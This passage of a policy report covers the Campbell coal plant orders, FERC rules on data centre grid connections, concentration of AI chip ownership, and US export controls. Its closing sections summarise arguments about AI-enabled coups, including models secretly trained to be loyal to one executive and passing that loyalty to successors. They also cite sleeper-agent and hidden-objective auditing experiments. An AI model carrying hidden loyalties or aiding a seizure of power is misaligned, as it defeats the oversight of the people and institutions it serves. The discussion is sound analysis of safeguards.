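Consumers Energy put the net cost of compliance at $259 million up to 30 June 2026, or roughly $640,000 a day since the first order. The plant earned $239 million from the MISO market over the same period, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. Adding the two gives a total cost of about $498 million. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the net cost had passed $300 million by November.

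The company is asking customers in Michigan and ten other states to pay. It told WVPE that a FERC order spreads the cost across the Midwest grid region (*Trump administration issues third order to keep west Michigan coal plant running*, 2025). FERC is still considering how much the company may recover, and approval is not automatic. On 1 October 2026, FERC rejected a cost-recovery plan for Centralia, a plant in Washington state under similar orders.

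If Campbell protects the whole region, it is reasonable for the whole region to pay. But the Energy Department, which gives the orders, does not bear the cost. The Pentagon has to spend money approved by Congress when it buys shares in a mine, whereas an emergency order adds the expense to electricity bills without a vote in Congress, and few customers will notice it. People near the plant also have to live with its pollution. From the first order to the end of June 2026, Campbell emitted about 2,000 tons of sulphur dioxide and 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, according to a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that sued.

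### A seventh order after the ruling

On 26 October 2026 the department asked the court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had wrongly required it to defer to the states, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the request. On 13 November, the day before the sixth order expired, Wright issued a seventh, which runs to 12 February 2027. The department's announcement did not mention the ruling.

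Strictly speaking, the department did not disobey the court, which had set aside one expired order without forbidding new ones. Under federal appeal rules, a pending request for rehearing also delays the formal effect of a ruling. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* nevertheless treats the department's action as defiance. The department did say that the conditions behind its original order persisted, and three judges had just found that those conditions were not an emergency.

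The court refused on 4 December to reconsider its decision (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The department has 90 days, until early March 2027, to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The seventh order will expire before then, and Wright could issue an eighth.

The court handled the legal question well. It was independent of the administration, gave detailed public reasons and established a rule that other courts can apply. But it did much less for the people paying for the plant. The challengers filed their petitions in July 2025 and waited more than 13 months for a ruling, while each order lasted only 90 days. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel asked the department to suspend its second order during the dispute (Michigan Attorney General, 2025), but the order ran its full term. By the time the challengers won, Campbell had stayed open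 15 months past its planned closing date, and the ruling did not decide who should bear the cost.

Later challenges should move faster now that the court has defined an emergency, especially if judges suspend an order before ruling on it. Congress could also change the statute. A Senate bill, S. 4337, would allow the department to delay a retirement only when the grid operator asks, and would require it to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. A House bill, H.R. 7977, would limit the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, which is stricter than the court's test. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

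## Data centres and the grid: who gets connected, who builds power plants, who pays

The Campbell orders kept an old power plant running, but the bigger disputes are about new demand: which data centres get a grid connection, who builds the plants to serve them, and who pays. The federal government and the states share authority over these decisions. In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC, the federal energy regulator, to claim more of that authority, but FERC claimed only part of what the department proposed.

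### How a data centre gets its power

A developer normally begins with the local utility, which in most states has a monopoly on supplying customers in its area. The utility, or whoever owns the nearby high-voltage lines, studies whether those lines can carry the extra load. If they can't, it plans "network upgrades" such as new lines and transformers. In much of the country a regional grid operator also takes part, because it runs the lines and the wholesale power market. The largest is PJM Interconnection, which covers 13 states and the District of Columbia. The utility usually buys transmission service for the data centre and adds the cost to the data centre's bill.

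New power plants often wait about five years for a connection, but published rules determine their place in the queue. There are often no such rules for very large customers. According to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, FERC found that the owners of the lines in some regions rely on ad hoc agreements to study new customers. The procedures do not appear in the tariff, the federally approved document that sets a grid operator's rates and terms, so outsiders have little way to check whether one data centre got ahead of another fairly.

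| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a data centre may occupy a site | mostly local government |
| Where power plants may be built | states |
| How to study a request for transmission service | grid operators and line owners, under FERC's rules |
| How utilities share the cost of high-voltage lines | FERC |
| How a utility's customers share its costs | state utility commissions |
| Which customers lose power first in a shortage | states |

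This division of authority matters most for who pays. FERC can stop one utility's customers from paying costs caused by another utility's customers, but it leaves the states to stop households from paying for a data centre served by their own utility. A state commission that sets rates badly can undo any protection FERC provides.

Households can end up paying for a data centre if a utility builds a power line for a project that never opens, or starts charging for the line years before the data centre buys enough electricity to cover its share of the cost. Both risks grow when demand forecasts are unreliable. Commonwealth Edison, the utility that serves Chicago, told the grid operator PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra demand from large customers by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had forecast a year earlier. Some of that growth may be real, but developers can also ask several utilities about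 the same project and build it in only one place.

### Amazon at the Susquehanna nuclear plant

A data centre can avoid part of this process by connecting directly to a power plant, an arrangement called co-location. In March 2024 the power company Talen Energy announced the sale to Amazon of a data centre campus beside its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for about $650 million. The plant can generate 2,520 megawatts, and its agreement with PJM allowed 300 of those to go directly to the campus. An amendment filed that June would have raised the limit to 480.

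According to Mondaq, opponents of the amendment claimed that it could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. The cost of the high-voltage grid is largely fixed, and customers share it roughly in proportion to their billed demand. When one customer's billed demand falls, the others must cover the difference. On a grid that costs $1 billion a year and serves 20,000 megawatts of billed demand, a data centre billed for 500 megawatts pays $25 million. If the grid operator bills it for only 50 megawatts, because a plant next door supplies the other 450, it pays about $2.5 million and other customers pay the remaining $22.5 million.

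Whether this is unfair depends on what happens when the plant next door breaks down. If the data centre then draws all 500 megawatts from the grid, the grid has to keep that capacity ready, and other customers are paying for the data centre's backup. If equipment limits it to 50 megawatts at all times, a smaller bill is reasonable. PJM's independent market monitor, which watches for abuses, took the first view, calling it an "illusion" that a data centre at a nuclear plant could be fully isolated from the grid.

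The $140 million was an estimate by parties to a dispute, and FERC did not adopt it as a finding. Spread evenly over the roughly 67 million people in PJM's region, it would be about $2 each a year. The larger worry was the precedent, because PJM expects 30 gigawatts of new data centre demand by 2030, more than 60 times the size of the proposed Amazon connection. If all of that demand shifted costs at the same rate, the total would approach $9 billion a year. This is an extreme case, since most data centres will not sit beside an existing plant, but it explains why Commissioner Mark Christie warned against large customers generally moving away from the shared grid.

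FERC rejected the amendment on 1 November 2024 on narrower grounds. It found that PJM had not shown why Susquehanna needed special terms instead of PJM's standard agreement for generators. The chairman, Willie Phillips, dissented and called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security". He argued that PJM had dealt with the reliability problems and that the arrangement justified unusual terms because it was unprecedented.

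Soon after the ruling, in June 2025, Talen announced a deal to supply Amazon with 1.9 gigawatts, equal to about three-quarters of Susquehanna's capacity. FERC had blocked an increase of 180 megawatts because of how the parties wanted to connect, but it had no comparable authority over whether one company should buy most of a nuclear plant's output.

In December 2025 FERC voted 5–0 to replace case-by-case disputes with general rules for co-location in PJM. A data centre can now choose how much grid service to buy. Morton (2026), in *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement*, gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt data centre with 900 megawatts of generation on site. It could buy 100 megawatts of firm service, and PJM would plan lines and generating capacity for only that amount. In exchange, the data centre must install equipment that keeps its grid use within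 the limit.

FERC also required co-located customers to pay for services that keep the grid stable, such as frequency regulation, based on their full demand. To serve a data centre directly from an existing plant, the plant's owner must go through PJM's full study and pay for any upgrades. FERC largely upheld these rules in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). POWER expected the complete system to start only in 2027.

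### The authority that FERC declined

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC set standard national procedures for connecting customers of more than 20 megawatts, who would pay 100% of the cost of the upgrades they needed. The Energy Secretary can propose a rule to FERC, but its five commissioners decide whether to adopt it. To justify the proposal, the department asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over any large customer's connection to the interstate transmission system. FERC had not historically regulated such connections, and state regulators objected.

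The proposal would have charged developers nationwide for every upgrade, protecting households in states with weak commissions. But it would also have centralised decisions by command, moving them from dozens of state bodies to a single federal one.

FERC answered on 18 June 2026 with six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, told the operator and the owners of its lines to justify their existing tariff or explain how they would fix it. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. The other main suggestions were these:

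- Studies of a large customer's request should take no more than 60 to 90 days.
- Applicants should pay a non-refundable fee and disclose similar requests they have made for the same project.
- The customer taking service for a data centre should guarantee a minimum contribution to the cost of upgrades, whether or not the data centre opens.
- Grid operators should publish searchable data on large customers and the estimated cost of upgrades for them.
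- Customers willing to cut their use when the grid is strained should have a form of service that reflects it.

FERC limited itself to transmission service, which it already regulated. According to Mondaq, it claimed authority over how grid operators study requests but declined to "comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of connecting large customers "at this time". In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) judged that FERC had done less than the administration wanted while keeping grid operators on a "short leash".

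Legal caution probably explains much of FERC's restraint. The commission had promised in April to act in a "legally durable" way, and a narrow claim is easier to defend now that courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The restraint may be temporary, since FERC left the original rulemaking open and Commissioner David LaCerte said the commission would "not hesitate" to use its full jurisdiction over transmission "if our hand is forced".

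AI competition influenced this proceeding more directly than it influenced the mining deals or the Campbell orders. FERC named "leading the global race on artificial intelligence" among its aims. PJM expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them. FERC's new rules still left existing contracts in place and let the states keep their powers.

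### PJM's shortage of power plants

Data centres need enough power generation as well as a grid connection. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The auction for 2027/28 fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability, according to FERC's order on a faster track for new plants (2026). The next auction, in July 2026, fell about 6.8 gigawatts short.

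The market monitor had proposed making large customers wait until there were enough power plants and lines to serve them. PJM's board preferred to connect them sooner if they brought their own generating capacity or agreed to be cut off before other customers. RTO Insider reports that the monitor filed a complaint in November 2025 and that FERC denied it.

On 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of the board's alternative too, approving only a registry of customers using 50 megawatts or more. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, FERC refused the rules on bringing capacity and on cutting off large customers before an emergency, saying they would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates" and appeared to discriminate against large customers. Data centres are mostly retail customers, and PJM had in effect tried to decide which retail customers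 would lose power and how much compensation they would get.

FERC's reasoning respects the limits of federal power, but it means PJM cannot single out data centres to be cut off before homes or hospitals until state regulators write the rules. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, and that the rules must come from the states, as Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports. Thirteen states and the District of Columbia would each have to act, and PJM expects the shortage to begin in 2027.

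PJM also wants to buy up to 6,831 megawatts of new capacity in a one-time auction, with commitments of up to 15 years. It would pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt per day. At that price, the full amount would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. FERC accepted the basic design in September but suspended the auction until the end of February 2027, mainly because PJM had not shown that it would divide the cost fairly. PJM planned to charge areas according to their expected growth in demand. FERC was concerned that this measure would miss large new customers already included in PJM's baseline forecast, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*. Areas with fewer new data centres could then pay too much.

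The delay also has a downside, since the region needs the plants soon. But 15 years is a long time for households to pay under a faulty formula. FERC raised the problem before anyone had signed a contract, whereas at Campbell the bills were already accumulating when the dispute over them began.

The grid operators responded to FERC's June orders on 16 November, after the original August deadline and near the end of the longest extension FERC had offered. According to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. That is at least four times as long as FERC suggested for studying a customer alone, but much shorter than the five years generators now wait. Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity,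 and disclosing costs.

### Data centres with their own power plants

Some developers would rather build their own power plants than wait for a grid connection. The IEA considers 30% to 70% spare capacity necessary for a site off the grid, so a 1,000-megawatt site would need 1,300 to 1,700 megawatts of generation. The co-located site in Morton's example needs only 900 megawatts of its own and buys the other 100 from the grid. Running off the grid is therefore expensive, and it uses turbines that utilities also want.

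Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to get power quickly for its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In spring 2025 an environmental law group counted 35 turbines there, with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts, and objected that they had no air permits. xAI said temporary turbines did not need permits. In July the county health department permitted 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. Residents could contest the pollution, but many of the turbines were running before the county ruled on a permit.

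Such plants disperse control of electricity in the simple sense that they add new owners in regions where a utility once owned most of the generation. The data centre also no longer depends on the utility's decision. Other customers may benefit too, because they avoid paying for plants and lines that the data centre would have required, and a company that misjudges demand for AI bears the loss itself.

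The new owners, however, are a small group of very large companies, and they generate power mainly for themselves. When a regulated utility builds a plant, it normally has to justify the cost to a state commission in a public proceeding where consumer groups can question its figures. A company that supplies its own data centre has no retail customers to charge, so the commission has no rate to set. The company still needs land and pollution permits, but nobody outside it examines whether the plant was the best use of scarce turbines and gas. If the company also owns the computing hardware, a few executives decide both how much power to produce and what to compute with it.

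The risk to the public is greatest when a data centre has its own power plant but relies on the grid for backup without paying for it. FERC's co-location rules address this by requiring customers to pay for the grid service they reserve and physically limiting them to that amount. A data centre that is entirely off the grid shifts fewer costs to others, but it avoids most of the public scrutiny that comes with a grid connection. Company-owned generation reduces utilities' control over supply, but it also moves investment decisions out of the forum where the public could most easily challenge them.

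### Texas and local opposition

Most of Texas has its own grid, largely outside FERC's jurisdiction, so the state can regulate both the grid operator and the retail customer. In 2025 its legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which covers customers with a demand of 75 megawatts or more. Those applying to connect must disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. Those that connect after 2025 must also be ready to lose power in a grid emergency. The state's utility commission reviews proposals to connect a new data centre directly to an existing power plant.

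These rules are close to the ones that PJM wanted and FERC said it could not impose. Texas could adopt them because elected legislators had authority over the whole problem. Texas voters who dislike the result know that those legislators are responsible, whereas a household in PJM's region would have to work out whether FERC, PJM, the state commission or the utility was responsible for its bill.

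Local governments have the blunter power to refuse land for data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large planned data centre after residents protested about its use of water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project on the same land under county jurisdiction. A council can therefore keep a data centre out of its territory without reducing the regional electricity demand that raises everyone's bills.

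Opponents have also turned to state legislatures, which can change how utilities divide their costs among customers. Reports listed alongside Sorg and Paullin's article describe Pennsylvania activists urging lawmakers to curb rising electricity bills, and a North Carolina bill that would slow data centres but encourage fossil-fuel plants. Such state laws could protect households better than a local refusal, because they apply wherever in the state the developer goes next.

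## Computing capacity: export licences, government stakes and a few large companies

Regulators can decide when a data centre gets a grid connection and how much it pays for one, but they have little control over who owns the chips inside. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five companies bought or designed the chips because they expected to profit from AI, not because a government ordered them to. Competition over AI therefore caused this concentration far more directly than it caused China's hold on gallium or rare earths.

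### Who owns the chips, where they are and who uses them

No public register of AI chips exists. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from the revenue that chip suppliers report, works out how many chips they sold, and assigns those chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them all into equivalents of one Nvidia processor, the H100. If an owner has nᵢ chips of type i, each able to perform rᵢ operations a second at 8-bit precision, then

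capacity in H100-equivalents = Σ nᵢ × (rᵢ / r of an H100).

Epoch converts chips into H100 equivalents using their peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch runs the calculation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and reports the median. It counts rented chips under the company that rents them out.

The shares depend on whether one counts owners or locations:

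| What Epoch counts | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity by owner | end of 2025 | 71% (the five companies alone) | just over 5% |
| Capacity by location, from customs records | since 2022, published October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Known large clusters by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, an older dataset limited to publicly known clusters. Smuggling may explain much of the difference between the two newer figures for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's share by owner then amounts to a little over a million H100-equivalents, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents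 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median raises China's share to between 8% and 10%.

These shares give very different scores on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index depending on whether they are grouped by company or by country. By company, Google's share adds 625 points (25²) and the other four add at least 529, the figure if they split their 46% equally. The total of about 1,150 is well below the American threshold of 1,800. By country, the United States' share alone adds 5,184. A French laboratory looking for chips can choose among several sellers, but the US government has authority over most of them.

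Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
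| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together that is about 6.1 million, less than a third of the world total. Most AI chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or serving the cloud companies' other customers. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI. Even so, no developer appears to have had more than about a tenth of the world's capacity, making it much less concentrated among developers than among owners.

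### The firms that make the chips

Nearly all these chips depend on ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's factories and three makers of high-bandwidth memory, the bottlenecks described earlier. Competition has grown in chip design. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, double that of the previous quarter. Google is therefore a serious alternative to Nvidia. But TSMC makes the chips for both, so a buyer who switches still depends on the same factories in Taiwan.

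Epoch expects Huawei, China's alternative to Nvidia, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. American export controls restrict both the chips China can buy and the components, such as memory, that it needs to make its own.

Chip production now limits how fast anyone can add computing capacity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that manufacturers cannot expand production quickly enough because new plants take years to build. In a shortage, suppliers must decide whom to serve first, and they usually record those decisions only in private contracts.

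### What Washington lets Nvidia sell to China

The US government controls AI chips mainly by regulation. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send advanced AI chips to China, and the bureau normally refused to grant one. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older processor, in return for 25% of the proceeds. According to Dawn's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, officials saw this as a compromise between selling China the newest chips and leaving the market to Huawei.

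In January 2026, a new rule replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports must not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Independent laboratories in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyers must screen their own customers.

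The Treasury receives the payment as an import duty. The seller brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States for testing, pays a 25% duty, and then exports them to China. Jacobs explains in *The US formalizes 25% tariff on Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips* that the duty rests on a law allowing tariffs for national security and exempts chips that stay in American data centres. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids charging for licence applications, which probably explains why the government taxes these chips when they enter the country. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter ending in October 2026. A 25% duty on that amount would have raised $600 million, although the true figure depends on the declared import value. The arrangement gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that its own experts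 may consider dangerous.

Officials have a lot of discretion. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the bureau had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. Tencent received approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, though the Pentagon says both have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The bureau replies that its rule adds security requirements and that it has kept Congress informed.

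Export approval does not guarantee delivery, because each H200 sale also needs the consent of Beijing and Nvidia. Beijing restricts imports of the chip to encourage the use of Chinese processors, and about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped shipping the chips without publicly explaining why.

The public learned the totals only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications confidential but lets congressional committees request them. It also exempts licensing decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review, so a company refused a licence has little chance in court unless it can raise a constitutional claim. On this point American law is closer to Chinese law than one might conclude from the Campbell case. The main difference is that Congress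 can obtain and publish the records.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Export licences originally covered only physical shipments, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. On 16 November 2026 the bureau issued a rule restricting this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, or its foreign subsidiary, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using more than 2,000 times that much computing power at the end of 2025.

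The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. It continues to apply after delivery. A Malaysian operator that already owns covered chips needs American permission to give a Chinese customer access above the limit. China claimed similar authority over foreign factories in its suspended notice of October 2025.

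A scandal seems to have hastened the rule. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly criticised the department for its delay. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes Rush Doshi, a former Biden official, who credits the controversy for the new rule. However, the House had passed a bill on remote access in January, so the idea was already well advanced.

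### The Intel stake and the White House accord

The government's stake in Intel also gives it some control through ownership. Intel is the only American company that both designs and makes advanced processors, though it has few customers for its AI chips. Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. As with USA Rare Earth, the government received shares for money it would once have given as a grant.

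The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors, with limited exceptions. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant discourages Intel from selling its factories, which is the decision the government cares about most.

Officials can also influence Intel by means other than the stake. President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign two weeks before the government agreed to take the stake, and dropped the demand after meeting him. The government also sets chip tariffs, licenses exports and buys processors, so it can help or harm Intel's competitors while owning part of Intel. Fear of dependence on Taiwan explains the investment better than AI alone, since the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, before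 the release of ChatGPT. If Intel became a second source of advanced AI chips, the stake would make manufacturing less concentrated.

The White House accord gives the government much less. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. He later chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". An auditor might discover problems that outsiders cannot see, but the public gains little unless someone publishes the findings or acts on them.

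| Instrument | What officials decide | What companies decide |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | which foreign buyers may receive chips, how many and on what terms | whether to apply, whether to ship, and the price |
| Intel stake | whether to use the warrant or sell the shares | products, customers, investment and managers |
| White House accord | nothing binding | whether to comply |

None of these instruments lets officials dictate what a company trains on its chips in the United States. The Defense Production Act comes closer, because a priority order could require a cloud company to fill a federal contract before its other orders.

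### Proposals for a single government project

Some people want the state to take charge of advanced AI altogether. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted such a project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that private laboratories could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that start-ups should not control a technology of such military importance. He also argued that a single project could slow down for safety without falling behind an American competitor.

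The first objection is that China might sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state bid for dominance would frighten rivals into hacking the project or even attacking its data centres. A project that needs gigawatts of electricity would be hard to hide from them. Supporters can reply that China will feel threatened by American AI whoever builds it, but it is harder to reassure China about an openly military programme.

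The other main objection is about the concentration of power at home. Forethought, a research institute, tentatively opposed centralising in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), chiefly because several projects can check one another. A government project would at least answer to elected officials, which a company does not. But the record of the Atomic Energy Commission suggests that this accountability could be limited, because eighteen legislators had access to its secrets and voters knew too little to judge those legislators.

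The government would also find it harder to create a monopoly now than in 1946. It had built the atomic plants itself, whereas private companies own most of today's chips. According to Epoch, the government's largest public supercomputer, El Capitan, had less than a quarter of the performance of the biggest private cluster in May 2025. The power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expired in 1953, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an administration could seize the companies' data centres. A contract with two or three favoured companies would be quicker, and would leave their owners in place while adding government secrecy to the companies' own.

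### Ways to spread capacity

Public computing centres would let universities and small companies use computing power without renting it from the firms they may want to study or compete with. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that researchers need enough capacity to test companies' claims independently. CNAS wants Congress to spend much more on the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing, because rising chip prices are shutting them out. Epoch found that the total performance of public clusters grew 1.8 times a year up to 2025, compared with 2.7 times for private ones.

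Public programmes can be slow, as Europe's has been. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) compares the European Commission's gigafactories with OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories, and Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. By December Abilene was running an estimated 100,000 chips, the number planned for one gigafactory, while the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals.

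Even a well-funded centre has to decide whose project runs first. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, points out that public centres move the power to refuse projects from investors to whoever writes the allocation rules, and that national AI programmes have tended to favour a few "national-champion" suppliers. A public centre could reduce these risks by publishing its rules and letting rejected applicants appeal, which cloud companies don't have to do.

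Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose an alliance of democracies that would speed up each other's projects, invest jointly in critical minerals and share rules on reporting accidents. They use a financial model to compare 100-megawatt data centres in ten countries. In the model, a year's delay costs an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. They estimate that a project takes 24 months in the United States and 42 in Germany. Governments that want data centres should therefore shorten the wait rather than offer subsidies.

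This would spread data centres across more countries, but American companies might own many of them. Faster permits could also weaken the local hearings where residents contest a project, unless governments speed up their own work and leave the hearings unchanged. The paper's aim is for democracies together to stay ahead of China, which could happen even if a few companies owned most of the data centres within the alliance.

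Competition law could address ownership more directly. Authorities can block mergers, examine partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, and require suppliers to make switching easier. They have less power over a company that grows by buying or designing more chips, as Google did to reach a quarter of world capacity. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft together took 67% of spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. Marciniak concludes that competition law is necessary but insufficient, and would add independent review of decisions that affect people's rights.

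### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper published by Forethought, that advanced AI could remove a limit on political power, which is that a would-be dictator has always needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can resign or leak information, and engineers can stop the machines. If AI systems could do these people's jobs as well as the best human experts, whoever controlled the systems could do without their cooperation.

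The paper describes two ways someone might get control. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems trained to obey him personally, and each step could look like an ordinary gain in efficiency. Or an executive could secretly train a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users. If that model helped build its successors, it could pass on this loyalty, and the army might eventually buy systems that were already secretly loyal to him.

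Exclusive access is the route that depends most on computing capacity. If AI became good enough to do AI research, the company with the most chips could run millions of automated researchers, improve its models faster than its rivals and turn a small lead into a large one. A few people there would then have strategic planning, weapons design and hacking abilities that no court, legislature or other company could match. They would still need force, probably including military robots. According to the paper, past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

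The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the need for other people's consent. Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and outside auditors should check the models for secret loyalties. Security should be strong enough to stop any one insider from altering a model unnoticed. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers. Companies should share their strongest capabilities with more than one branch of government and disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power.

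Experiments provide some evidence on hidden loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a secret goal in a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send it questions failed. Secret loyalties therefore seem feasible. Auditors have a fair chance of finding them if companies give them enough access, although a conspirator would presumably hide the goal more carefully than researchers setting a test.

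The scenario needs abilities that do not yet exist, above all robots that could hold a capital city. Data centres also depend on power stations, technicians and spare parts, so opponents could remove the plotters' main advantage by cutting a power line. This dependence gives good protection for now, but it will give less if robots also take over the work of supplying and maintaining data centres.

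Another difficulty with the safeguards is that a model that must refuse illegal orders needs some way to identify them, and officials attempting a coup rarely call it one. At Campbell, the federal government relied on a disputed reading of an emergency law for more than 15 months before a court rejected it. A model that refused every contested order would be useless to a government, but one that obeyed until a court ruled might refuse too late. Having several independent suppliers, and human officers with authority to stop an operation, would help in such cases because neither safeguard relies on a machine to settle constitutional law.

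### Changing leaders and open models

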